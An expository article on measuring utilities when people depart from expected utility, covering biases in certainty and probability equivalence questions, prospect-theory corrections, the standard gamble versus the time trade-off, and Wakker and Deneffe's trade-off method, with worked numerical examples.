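# Measuring utility when people depart from expected utility: the trade-off method and prospect-theory corrections

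## Why do different lottery questions give one person different utilities?

Utility measurement puts numbers on how much a person values the possible outcomes of a decision, such as sums of money, years of life or states of health. Decision analysts, who advise people facing uncertain choices, use the numbers to work out which option is best for that person. Health researchers use them to compare treatments. The numbers usually come from asking people about imaginary lotteries, where a lottery is any option that gives stated outcomes with stated probabilities. The notation (X, p; r) means X with probability p and r otherwise, so ($1,600, 0.5; $0) is a coin toss for $1,600. The analyst looks for two options that the person finds equally good, then uses expected utility theory to calculate utilities from that indifference.

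People do not choose as expected utility requires, so a person's measured utilities change with the kind of lottery question the analyst asks. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed one remedy, the trade-off method, which uses a new kind of question whose results do not depend on how a person treats probabilities. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) kept the old questions and proposed formulas to correct the answers for known biases.

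### From a ranking to a scale

Someone who likes money ranks $0 below $400 and $400 below $1,600. That ranking settles every choice between sure amounts, but not the choice between $400 for certain and a coin toss that pays $1,600 or nothing. If $0, $400 and $1,600 have utilities of 0, 3 and 10, the coin toss averages 5, which beats 3. If the utilities are 0, 7 and 10, the ranking is the same but the sure $400 is better. Utilities therefore have to show how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as their order.

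Utility is measured on an interval scale, so its zero and unit are arbitrary, but ratios of differences have meaning. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but if Monday warmed up twice as much as Tuesday in Celsius, it did so in Fahrenheit too. In *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, Machina (1985) states that a second utility function U* represents the same preferences as U if and only if U*(x) = aU(x) + b, with a greater than zero. Analysts use this freedom to give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.

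Expected utility is the theory that a lottery is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For two outcomes:

EU(X, p; r) = p·U(X) + (1 − p)·U(r)

The idea dates from the eighteenth century, when Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli used it to solve a puzzle described in *Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990). Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays you $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The average payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Cramer and Bernoulli argued that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice a gain of $1,000. If utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, a person who owns $50,000 should value the game at about $9.

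In expected utility theory, the shape of the utility curve alone explains a person's attitude to risk. If the curve flattens as money increases, the person would rather have a lottery's average payoff for sure than play the lottery. An analyst who relies on the theory therefore attributes any caution in the answers to the curvature of utility, even if it has another source.

The theory also turns an indifference into an equation. If a sure outcome x is exactly as good as (X, p; r), then

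U(x) = p·U(X) + (1 − p)·U(r)

and, after rearranging,

[U(x) − U(r)] / [U(X) − U(r)] = p.

The left side of the equation is a ratio of utility differences, which an interval scale determines, and the right side is a probability. The indifference involves four quantities (x, X, r and p), and the analyst can fix any three and ask the person for the fourth.

### Two ways to ask

In the certainty equivalence method the analyst fixes the lottery and asks which sure outcome is as good. With U($0) = 0 and U($1,600) = 1, the sure amount x that matches ($1,600, p; $0) has utility

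U(x) = p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p.

Suppose Ana, whose answers fit expected utility, says that $400 for sure is as good as a coin toss between $1,600 and $0. Then U($400) = 0.5. The analyst now uses her answer to build new lotteries. A coin toss between $400 and $0 has expected utility 0.25, and Ana matches it with $100. A coin toss between $1,600 and $400 has expected utility 0.75, and she matches it with $900. The analyst now has three points on her utility curve and can find as many more as needed by halving the intervals again.

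In the probability equivalence method the analyst fixes the sure outcome and asks which probability makes the lottery as good. The equation is the same, but now p is the answer:

U(x) = p, where x is as good as ($1,600, p; $0).

When asked what chance of winning $1,600 would be as good as $400 for sure, Ana says 0.5, so again U($400) = 0.5. Health researchers call this method the standard gamble. In their questions, the sure outcome is usually life with a chronic condition, and the lottery offers full health with probability p and death otherwise.

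Ana must give the same curve under both methods because both record the same fact, that she finds $400 as good as ($1,600, 0.5; $0). The two questions differ only in which value she fills in. The analyst's choice of probability in the certainty equivalence method does not matter either. Machina works through the general case: with a fixed probability p, the first answer has utility p, the next has p² and the one after that has p + (1 − p)p. With p = 3/4, these utilities are 0.75, 0.5625 and 0.9375. The first is again the utility of Ana's $900, and the other two give new points, but for an expected-utility maximiser all three points lie on the curve that the coin tosses gave.

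### What people answer

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking each person for a certainty equivalent and later asking a related probability question, or in the reverse order. Someone who had matched the coin toss with $400 should answer 0.5 when asked for the probability that matches $400. Four experiments covered gains and losses and both orders of questioning, and all produced serious inconsistencies. Their size depended strongly on the person's initial attitude to risk and on whether the question concerned gains or losses, so an analyst could not correct for them by subtracting a constant.

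Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, summarise the 1985 result as systematically higher utilities from probability equivalence than from certainty equivalence. Suppose a respondent less consistent than Ana values the coin toss at $400, but later wants a 60 percent chance of $1,600 to give up a sure $400. The first answer gives $400 a utility of 0.5, and the second gives it 0.6.

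Careless answering could explain some scatter, and Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random errors can also produce a systematic bias, but not the pattern they observed. Their result is also harder to explain than a failure in a plain test of expected utility, because distorted probabilities would not produce it. If a person treats a stated probability of 0.5 as if it were 0.4, the distortion enters both questions in the same way, and the two answers should still agree. Something else must therefore differ between the questions. Hershey and Schoemaker proposed that respondents who are offered a fixed $400 start to think of it as already theirs, so they see the lottery as a mixture of possible gain and possible loss rather than a chance to win. People are more cautious about such mixtures and ask for better odds.

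Other experiments used only certainty equivalence and varied the probability. According to Machina, Uday Karmarkar found in 1974 an almost universal tendency for higher probabilities to produce higher utility curves. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found a weaker form of the same effect in the early 1980s. On Ana's curve, $900 has utility 0.75. A typical respondent whose coin-toss answers produce the same curve might value a 75 percent chance of $1,600 at only $700, which would give $700 a utility of 0.75 instead. De Neufville and Delquie (1988), in *A Model of the Influence of Certainty and Probability "Effects"*, add that the dependence on probability is stronger in more risk-averse people. Unlike the results of the 1985 experiments, these results could be explained entirely by the way people distort probabilities.

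McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, criticized the conventional methods mainly for this dependence. They also objected to chaining questions, because an error in the first answer, $400, carries into every later lottery that contains the $400 and may grow. They proposed comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead of with sure amounts. In place of a sure $400, the analyst offers ($400, 0.5; $0) and asks for the probability q that makes ($1,600, q; $0) equally attractive. Under expected utility, 0.5·U($400) = q, so an answer of 0.25 means U($400) = 0.5.

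They reported experimental support for the procedure, but the evidence was thin. According to Andreoni and Sprenger's *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2011), the experiment had nine subjects, who answered questions about hypothetical money. Andreoni and Sprenger ran their own experiment with 76 students and a closely related method. Expected utility did well over most of the range of probabilities, but at probabilities of 0.95 and above it failed for about 40 percent of the students. This fits the suspicion that sure outcomes cause much of the trouble. Both conventional methods include a sure outcome in every question, and expected utility seems to describe people worst when one option is certain.

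Certainty cannot be the only cause, though. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, a rival account of how people choose under risk, offered people two choices in which no outcome was certain. Machina reports that 86 percent preferred a 90 percent chance of $3,000 to a 45 percent chance of $6,000, while 73 percent preferred a 0.1 percent chance of $6,000 to a 0.2 percent chance of $3,000. If we set U($0) = 0 and U($6,000) = 1, the majority's first answer implies that U($3,000) is above one half, and its second implies that U($3,000) is below one half. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59 percent of them gave both majority answers, and no utility curve fits both.

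A more radical explanation is that people have no single set of utilities for the questions to reveal. People may choose one bet and yet put a higher price on another. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which Machina describes, 127 of 173 subjects asked a higher selling price for the bet with the bigger prize every time they had chosen the bet with the better odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that choices depend mostly on probabilities and prices mostly on dollar amounts. People state an amount of money in certainty equivalence and a probability in probability equivalence, so a similar shift of attention could make their answers differ. Hershey and Schoemaker considered this, along with anchoring, regret and other explanations, and concluded that none could by itself produce the pattern they found, but that the shift in what people count as a loss could. Their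 conclusion is a reason to keep looking for a single set of utilities behind the inconsistent answers, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

### Reading answers and giving advice

Analysts use expected utility to infer a person's utilities from their answers, and then to calculate which option the person should take. The calculation is prescriptive, meaning that it concerns how people should choose. The inference is descriptive, because it works only if people follow expected utility when they answer the questions.

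The two are easy to run together. Analysts have defended the expected-utility reading of answers, Bleichrodt and colleagues note in the 2005 paper, on the ground that decision analysis is a prescriptive exercise and expected utility the leading prescriptive theory. But a good rule for making decisions may be a poor account of how a respondent arrived at "$400". Wakker and Deneffe take expected utility as the proper standard and still insist that eliciting utilities is "a descriptive activity". Someone can hold both views without contradiction, and both remedies start from that combination. (Whether expected utility deserves its place as the standard is a separate dispute.)

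A biased utility matters because the final calculation uses it uncorrected, so the bias can change the recommendation. Suppose a patient with chronic pain is considering an operation that restores full health with probability 0.85 and otherwise kills. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, the operation has an expected utility of 0.85. With the same patient, surgeon and decision theory, the analyst would advise against surgery if one way of asking put life with the pain at 0.90, but recommend it if another put it at 0.80.

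These errors don't average out over many patients, because the methods tend to differ in the same direction. If the utility of living with the pain is 0.90, a cure is worth 0.10, and if it is 0.80, a cure is worth 0.20, so a health service comparing treatments could misjudge the benefit by a factor of two. When the methods disagree, at least one of the numbers is wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

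Pointing out the inconsistency and letting the person think again may not remove it. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, violated expected utility when he first saw a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and on reflection decided that he had made a mistake. But according to Machina, researchers in three sets of experiments gave subjects written arguments for and against the expected-utility position on problems like Allais's, and none found a predominant net swing towards it.

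Wakker and Deneffe still want analysts to resolve inconsistencies with the client where they can. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose their corrections for cases where such interactive sessions are not possible. The analyst then has only the answers people gave, and needs a theory of how people actually respond to lotteries to work back to the utilities.

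## How do probability weighting, loss aversion and reference points distort the answers?

Prospect theory, like expected utility, scores a lottery by adding up weighted utilities, but the weights are not the stated probabilities. People also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Each of these effects can bias the measured utility upward or downward, depending on the question the analyst asks.

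### The formulas for two outcomes

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory its current form. Their 1979 version transformed the probability of each outcome separately, and for some lotteries it implied that people would pick a plainly worse option. The 1992 version avoids this because it uses the approach of rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank in the lottery as well as its probability. In a coin toss between $400 and $100, the better outcome might get a weight of 0.42 and the worse one the remaining 0.58, although the two are equally likely.

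The reference point can move from one survey question to the next, so Bleichrodt and colleagues, in their 2005 paper, wrote the formulas with a movable one. Call it x₀, let w⁺ and w⁻ be the weighting functions for gains and losses, and let X be the better outcome of the lottery (X, p; r). If neither outcome is worse than x₀, the value of the lottery is

w⁺(p)·U(X) + [1 − w⁺(p)]·U(r).

The reference point has dropped out, and the formula is the same as in rank-dependent utility. If neither outcome is better than x₀, the value is

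U(x₀) − λ·{w⁻(1 − p)·[U(x₀) − U(r)] + [1 − w⁻(1 − p)]·[U(x₀) − U(X)]},

where λ is the loss aversion coefficient, the factor by which a loss counts for more than an equal gain. If X is a gain and r a loss, the value is

U(x₀) + w⁺(p)·[U(X) − U(x₀)] − λ·w⁻(1 − p)·[U(x₀) − U(r)].

All three formulas turn into expected utility if w⁺(p) = w⁻(p) = p and λ = 1.

Loss aversion affects only choices that involve both gains and losses. If every outcome is a loss, the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies them all, including any sure loss, so it doesn't change which option is preferred.

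Tversky and Kahneman build the loss-aversion coefficient λ into the utility curve, which makes the curve steeper below the reference point than above it. Bleichrodt and colleagues keep λ separate because they want an analyst to be able to use U for advice, and U shouldn't change whenever a new question changes the person's reference point. They also have to assume that λ and the two weighting functions stay the same when the reference point moves.

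### The 1992 estimates

Tversky and Kahneman proposed one formula for both weighting functions, with a separate value of γ for gains and for losses:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Values of γ somewhat below 1 bend the curve into an inverse S, so small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

They estimated the parameters from the answers of 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between lotteries and lists of sure amounts. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and the median λ was 2.25. The utility curve was close to a straight line, with the utility of a gain of x dollars growing as x^0.88. The median values of γ give these weights:

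| Stated probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for gains | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Weight for losses | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

People overweight low probabilities and underweight higher ones, with the switch falling between 0.30 and 0.40. Changes in probability matter most near 0 and 1. Raising the chance of a gain from 0 to 0.10 adds 0.19 to its weight, and raising it from 0.90 to 1 adds 0.29, but raising it from 0.30 to 0.40 adds only about 0.05.

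The students' raw answers show the pattern. Their median cash value for a 5 percent chance of $100 was $14, almost three times the average payoff, but they valued a 50 percent chance at only $36 and a 95 percent chance at $78. The fitted formulas give about $10, $37 and $77, which are close to the medians except at 5 percent.

Researchers have borrowed these numbers ever since, though they come from only 25 students, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves emphasized the shapes of the curves rather than the parameter values. Later work has supported the shapes. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ and found a mean of 1.955, somewhat below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of the other parameters from 166 papers. On its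 index of sensitivity to probability, where 1 means that people respond fully to changes in probability, the mean was 0.68. However, the estimates vary widely between studies, and partly with how the questions are asked, which prospect theory does not predict.

### What weighting does to a certainty equivalent

Ana's answers about coin tosses fitted a utility that grows with the square root of money. Suppose Ben has the same utility curve but weights probabilities as in the table. An analyst asks each of them what sure amount is as good as an even chance of $400 or nothing.

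The utility of $400 is its square root, 20. Ana values the lottery at 0.5 × 20 = 10, which is the utility of $100, so she answers $100. Ben gives the $400 a weight of 0.42 and values the lottery at about 8.4, so he answers $71. The analyst, who assumes expected utility, records U($71) = 0.5 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $400, but the correct value is 8.4/20, or 0.42.

The analyst attributes Ben's extra caution to a more sharply curved utility function, and a power function fitted to his answer has an exponent of 0.40 instead of 0.50. Halving the intervals with further coin tosses doesn't help. Ben values a toss between $71 and nothing at $13, and a toss between $400 and $71 at $177. The analyst records utilities of 0.25 for $13 and 0.75 for $177, but the true ones are 0.18 and 0.66.

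The size and even the direction of the error depend on the probability the analyst chooses. Ben would value a 75 percent chance of $400 at $129, which an expected-utility analyst would read as an exponent of 0.25. He would value a 5 percent chance at $7, which gives an exponent of 0.74 and makes him look less cautious than he would be if he followed expected utility. Although Ben's utility never changes, higher probabilities produce higher utility curves, as Karmarkar found in 1974.

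Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008), in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, measured this bias in real answers. They asked 48 graduate students in France for certainty equivalents of lotteries with prizes of up to €10,000, and used the data from 47. When they assumed expected utility, the median exponent for gains was 0.80 if the probability of the better prize was one half, but 0.53 if it was two thirds. When they estimated the weight of each probability along with the utility curve, the median exponent from the even-chance questions rose to 0.86, and the two probabilities no longer gave significantly different curves.

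The bias at one half was modest because these students gave that probability a median weight of 0.46, closer to the true 0.5 than Ben's 0.42. Their answers about losses fit this explanation. At a probability of one third, their median weight was 0.34, so they hardly distorted it, and both theories gave the same median exponent, 1.06, which for losses means a slightly concave utility curve. At one half, where they underweighted the probability of a loss, expected utility ignored the weighting and gave an exponent of 0.90, which made the curve look convex.

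All these exponents depend on the assumption that utility follows a power function, but Abdellaoui and colleagues got similar results with two other types of curve. The comparison also shows why an analyst can't infer the curvature of utility directly from caution. If Ben underweighted a probability of one half strongly enough, he could refuse fair bets even if his utility curve were straight or convex.

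### Loss aversion and the sure outcome

Tversky and Kahneman's students wanted a possible gain of $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100. This reluctance depends on the reference point. In another set of questions, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. They wanted the larger amount to be $62 more than the $50 prize to make up for the extra $30 of possible loss. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything, the students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference. Rank-dependent utility has no reference point and cannot explain such a large change.

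Hershey and Schoemaker proposed that people answering a probability equivalence question treat the sure amount as already theirs, so they see possible losses even though the question usually mentions none. The sure amount is an obvious reference point because it stays fixed while the person adjusts the odds. If the sure amount is $100 and the lottery pays $400 or nothing, the person would see winning as a gain of $300 and getting nothing as a loss of $100.

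Suppose someone with the square-root curve weights probabilities correctly but has a λ of 2.25. The step up from $100 to $400 is worth 10 units of utility, and so is the step down from $100 to nothing. Without loss aversion, a probability of 0.5 would balance them. With it, the step down counts as 22.5, and the probability has to rise until

10p = 22.5(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.69. The analyst reads the answer as a utility and records 0.69 for $100 when the truth is 0.50. If the person also has the weights in the table, the answer rises to 0.79, because a high chance of a gain gets too little weight and a low chance of a loss gets too much. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker run this reasoning in reverse to recover the utility from the stated probability.

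### The reference point in certainty equivalence questions

In a certainty equivalence question, the analyst fixes a lottery and asks what sure amount the person finds equally good. Because the sure amount keeps changing, it makes a poor reference point. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that people take their reference point from the option whose terms stay fixed. Here that is the lottery, so the reference point should be one of its outcomes. Loss aversion then plays no part if the reference point is the worst outcome, because the person sees only gains, or if it is the best, because the person sees only losses.

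This explains why a shift of reference point could account for the inconsistencies in the 1985 experiments, while probability weighting alone could not. Ben, taking $0 as his reference point, judged $71 to be as good as an even chance of $400. If the analyst now offers him a sure $71 and asks what chance of $400 would be as good, his weighting function is the same, but he sees the $71 as something he can lose. With a λ of 2.25, he would ask for a chance of about 70 percent. The first answer gives $71 a utility of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.7, while its true utility is 0.42.

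Although loss aversion does not affect certainty equivalents, the reference point still matters because people weight gains and losses differently. If Ben took the $400 as his reference point, the bad outcome would be a loss with a weight of 0.45, leaving 0.55 for the $400. He would then answer $119 instead of $71, and the utility of 0.5 that the analyst assigns to his answer would be too low instead of too high. In health questions, the lottery's two outcomes are usually full health and death, and Bleichrodt and colleagues report that the 2001 data suggest people took death as their reference point. Probability weighting would then bias the measured utilities upward at probabilities above about one third.

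Prospect theory does not specify where the reference point lies. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that nobody has a formal theory of how people frame a choice, so the rule about the fixed option is an extra assumption. It is plausible, and Bleichrodt and colleagues cite several experiments that support it. But anyone who uses prospect theory to predict the direction of a bias relies on that rule as well as on the theory's formulas.

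### The pull of the answer scale

People also tend to give more weight to the attribute they answer in, which psychologists call scale compatibility. Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that people who had to name a price gave more weight to money, and someone who has to name a number of years would likewise give more weight to time.

Prospect theory does not account for scale compatibility, because its formulas give a lottery one value for a given reference point, whether the person reports that value in dollars or as a probability. Tversky and Kahneman note that people use shortcuts that depend on the method of elicitation, and they give this as one reason any formal theory of choice can only be approximate.

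Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities …*, worked out how scale compatibility would affect the standard gamble, the health version of probability equivalence. The person answers with a probability, but the question contains three: 1 for life with the chronic condition, p for full health and 1 − p for death. If the person focuses on the certainty of the sure option or on the risk of death, the lottery looks worse and they require a higher p. If they focus on the chance of full health, the lottery looks better and they accept a lower p. Scale compatibility alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

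This extra attention differs from the weighting function w. It should disappear if the person answers in years instead of probabilities, whereas someone who underweights a 70 percent chance will do so whatever scale they answer on.

### Standard gamble and time trade-off

The other common method in health surveys, the time trade-off, involves no lottery. Respondents say how many years in full health are as good as a longer time with a chronic condition. If 16 healthy years are as good as 25 years with the condition, the condition has a utility of 16/25, or 0.64. Researchers have repeatedly found that the standard gamble gives higher utilities than the time trade-off.

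The traditional explanation is that the time trade-off treats every year as equally valuable. If later years add less utility than earlier ones, people lose less by giving up the last few, and the method makes the condition look worse than it is. Suppose someone considers 25 years with the condition as good as 16 healthy years. The method then gives the condition a utility of 16/25, or 0.64. But if the utility of a healthy life grows with the square root of its length, 16 healthy years have a utility of 4 and 25 have a utility of 5, so the condition has a utility of 4/5, or 0.80.

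Bleichrodt accepts that this happens but argues that it cannot be the whole story. The standard gamble compares equal lengths of life and needs no assumption about how the utility of years grows. If curvature were the only difference, the standard gamble could never reflect people's preferences less well than the time trade-off. Yet several studies had found that the time trade-off reflected them better. His alternative is to add up the biases in each method:

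| Source of bias | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility of years | None | Downward |
| Probability weighting | Usually upward | None |
| Loss aversion | Upward | Upward |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Upward |

Probability weighting usually raises standard gamble utilities because people's answers are generally well above 0.35, where they underweight probabilities. In Bleichrodt's example, a person answers 0.70 but gives that probability a weight of only 0.55. The usual formula puts the utility of the condition at 0.70, but the true utility is 0.55.

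Loss aversion affects the time trade-off even though the method involves no risk. The person starts from 25 years with the condition and considers giving up years in return for better health. The lost years weigh more heavily than the improvement, so the person gives up fewer and might answer 18 healthy years instead of 16. That raises the measured utility from 0.64 to 0.72. Scale compatibility also raises the measured utility, because answering in years draws attention to years and makes the person even less willing to give them up.

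Reversing the question would separate loss aversion from scale compatibility. The analyst could ask how many years with the condition are as good as 16 healthy years. The person would now start from full health, see the condition as a loss and demand extra years to accept it, say 28 instead of 25. The measured utility would fall to 16/28, or 0.57, so loss aversion would lower the utility instead of raising it. Scale compatibility would still raise it, because the person would give the extra years more weight and so need fewer of them.

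The biases of the standard gamble therefore mostly add up, while those of the time trade-off partly offset each other. This would explain both the gap between the methods and the time trade-off's better record. Bleichrodt also cites his earlier study with Johannesson, in which time trade-off utilities agreed best with people's preferences when the researchers treated all years as equally valuable. If curvature were the only bias, correcting for it should have improved the agreement.

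Bleichrodt concludes only tentatively that the biases roughly cancel. The directions of bias in the table come from average findings, and individuals vary a great deal, so a person with little loss aversion but a strongly curved utility of years would still get a time trade-off utility that is too low. For the average respondent, however, the argument counts against some researchers' earlier proposal to adjust time trade-off answers for curvature alone. That adjustment would remove the one downward bias and leave the upward ones, so the adjusted utilities could be further from the truth than the original answers.

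## How does the trade-off method find utilities without knowing the probability weights?

Ben gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.50, so an analyst who assumes expected utility gets his utilities wrong. The analyst could try to estimate that weight and correct for it, but Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method, which is unrelated to the time trade-off used in health surveys, works without it. The unknown weight affects every answer in the same way, so it drops out when the analyst compares one answer with the next.

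### The questions

Each question compares two lotteries with the same probabilities. The analyst chooses a probability p, a starting outcome x₀ and two more outcomes, r and R, with R better than r. (The prospect-theory formulas used x₀ for the reference point instead.) The outcomes r and R stay the same throughout. Wakker (2026), in *Suggestions for Presenting Tradeoff-Consistency Preference Conditions*, calls them gauge outcomes because the analyst measures everything else against them.

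Suppose p is one half, r is $9, R is $25 and x₀ is $100. The analyst describes a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and $25 on tails. Another coin toss pays only $9 on tails, and the analyst asks Ana how much it would have to pay on heads to be just as good. She says $144. If ~ means "is as good as", her answer is the outcome x₁ for which

(x₁, p; r) ~ (x₀, p; R).

The analyst now puts her $144 in place of the $100. One coin toss pays $144 on heads and $25 on tails, the other still pays $9 on tails, and Ana says it would have to pay $196 on heads. A third question, starting from $196, gives $256. In general, each new outcome xⱼ satisfies

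(xⱼ, p; r) ~ (xⱼ₋₁, p; R).

The amounts $100, $144, $196 and $256 form a standard sequence, which means that they are equally spaced in utility. If the analyst sets the utility of $100 to 0 and that of $256 to 1, then $144 has a utility of 1/3 and $196 a utility of 2/3. The analyst can work this out without knowing Ana's utility function. We know that her utility is the square root of money, so we can confirm the equal spacing from the square roots of the four amounts, which are 10, 12, 14 and 16.

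One answer can't show the shape of Ana's utility curve. She wants $44 more on heads to make up for $16 less on tails, but that could reflect her utilities, her view of the coin or both. Her series of answers does show the shape. The steps grow from $44 to $52 to $60, so each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Wakker and Deneffe give similar tests for particular types of curve. For example, utility is a power or logarithmic function if and only if multiplying a standard sequence by any positive number gives another standard sequence. Ana passes this test, because doubling her sequence gives $200, $288, $392 and $512, which are also equally spaced in utility for her.

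The gauge outcomes set the size of the steps. If R were $16 instead of $25, Ana would give up less on tails and her sequence would run $100, $121, $144, $169. The analyst would get a finer scale but would have to ask more questions to cover the same range. The method also takes one more question than conventional methods to find the same number of utilities, because the first answer only sets the unit.

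Wakker and Deneffe took the idea from the theory of choices between options with several attributes, where analysts measure one attribute, such as the price of a car, against another, such as its fuel consumption. In a trade-off question, the two attributes are the payment on heads and the payment on tails.

### Where the weight cancels

Under expected utility, Ana's first answer means that

p·U(x₁) + (1 − p)·U(r) = p·U(x₀) + (1 − p)·U(R),

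and therefore

p·[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] = (1 − p)·[U(R) − U(r)].

Her second answer gives, in the same way,

p·[U(x₂) − U(x₁)] = (1 − p)·[U(R) − U(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal. Dividing both by p leaves

U(x₂) − U(x₁) = U(x₁) − U(x₀).

The argument works for any p greater than zero. It also works if the person replaces p with something else, as long as the replacement is the same in both questions. In rank-dependent utility, the better outcome of a lottery has the weight w(p) and the worse one has the rest. The measured outcomes here are always better than the gauge outcomes, so the first answer means that

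w(p)·[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] = [1 − w(p)]·[U(R) − U(r)],

and the second that

w(p)·[U(x₂) − U(x₁)] = [1 − w(p)]·[U(R) − U(r)].

The analyst can divide by w(p) without knowing its value, and the two steps are again equal.

Prospect theory uses the same formula when all outcomes are gains. When all of them are losses, the first equation becomes

λ·[1 − w⁻(1 − p)]·[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·[U(R) − U(r)].

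The loss aversion coefficient λ multiplies both sides and cancels immediately. The weights then cancel between the first and second answers, as before.

Ben has Ana's utility curve but a weight of 0.42 for the better outcome. His first answer satisfies

0.42·(√x₁ − 10) = 0.58·(5 − 3),

so √x₁ is 12.76 and x₁ is $163. The whole sequences are:

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Each step in √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
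| Ana (weight 0.50) | $100 | $144 | $196 | $256 | 2.00 |
| Ben (weight 0.42) | $100 | $163 | $241 | $334 | 2.76 |

Ben's answers are higher than Ana's because he gives heads less weight, so he needs more money on heads to make up for the loss on tails. But his steps are also equal in utility. An analyst who fits a power function to either sequence gets the correct exponent of 0.50, which Ben's certainty equivalents did not give.

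After finding Ben's utilities, the analyst can use a certainty equivalent, which was a biased measure of utility, to estimate the probability weight that caused the bias. Suppose Ben says that $182 for sure is as good as a coin toss between $334 and $100. His standard sequence gives $334 a utility of 1 and $100 a utility of 0, so the utility of $182 equals the weight he puts on getting $334. Since $182 is a little above $163, which has a utility of 1/3, interpolation puts its utility at about 0.41, close to the true weight of 0.42.

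The effect of scale compatibility can cancel too. People who answer by naming a dollar amount for heads may give too much attention to what happens on heads. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the extra attention does no harm if it is the same in every question, because it then acts like a change in the weight. It doesn't cancel if it grows or shrinks along the sequence.

### What must stay the same

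The analyst has to use the same event in every question so that its weight stays the same. Under expected utility, this is enough for the weights to cancel. Under rank-dependent utility, the measured outcomes must also keep the same rank, which means being better than the gauge outcomes in every lottery or worse in every lottery. The analyst can ensure this by choosing r and R both below or both above the range of interest.

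Suppose the analyst keeps the gauge outcomes of $9 and $25 but starts Ben at $4. His answers are $13, $34 and $74, and the steps are worth 1.62, 2.24 and 2.76 units of utility. In the first question, the $4 is worse than the $25 paired with it, so it gets a weight of 0.58. By the third question, his $34 is better than the $25, so it gets a weight of 0.42. An analyst who assumed these steps were equal would misjudge the utility curve, although nothing in the answers looks unusual.

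Under prospect theory, the measured outcomes must also be all gains or all losses. If the sequence crosses the reference point, the weighting function changes and λ applies only to the losses. It is simplest to keep the gauge outcomes on the same side too. The reference point must also stay the same across questions. To put utilities for gains and losses on a single scale, an analyst has to measure two sequences and connect them with further questions. In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extend the trade-off method to measure loss aversion along with utility, without assuming any particular type of curve.

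Finally, the method needs an outcome that makes the two lotteries equally good. With money, some amount nearly always makes up for the loss on tails. Years of life are limited, and for this reason four participants in Wakker and Deneffe's 1996 experiment on life duration had no answer to the last question. The outcomes don't have to be numbers, but a short list of health states with nothing in between may contain no state that balances the lotteries. Probability equivalence is more convenient here, because the person adjusts the probability and the analyst can use as few outcomes as they like. The analyst also can't decide in advance where a standard sequence will end. Ana's ends at $256 and Ben's at $334, and the sequence of a person who underweights the coin more strongly would end higher still.

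### Unknown and verbal probabilities

Because p cancels, neither the analyst nor the person needs to know it. The questions can therefore refer to a real event, such as the success of an operation or a rise in the stock market. An investor might say what return in a rising market would make up for a lower return in a falling one. The investor's view of the market affects how long the steps are, as Ben's weight did, but not whether they are equal.

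The analyst can even describe the probability in words, saying that the person will "probably" receive one outcome and otherwise the other. People disagree about what "probably" means, but the method only requires each person to give it the same weight throughout. Wakker and Deneffe suggest telling people that it stands for the same likelihood in every lottery. Certainty equivalence needs a numerical probability because that number becomes the utility.

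This could matter for people who find numerical lotteries artificial. Wakker and Deneffe cite a 1972 study by Dyckman and Salomon in which utilities measured with random devices, such as colored chips in a box, differed from those measured in simulated business decisions and usually indicated more caution. But Wakker and Deneffe expect most people to answer trade-off questions better when they know the probabilities, so they don't recommend vague probabilities in general. They left the probabilities out of their own experiments to try the method under difficult conditions.

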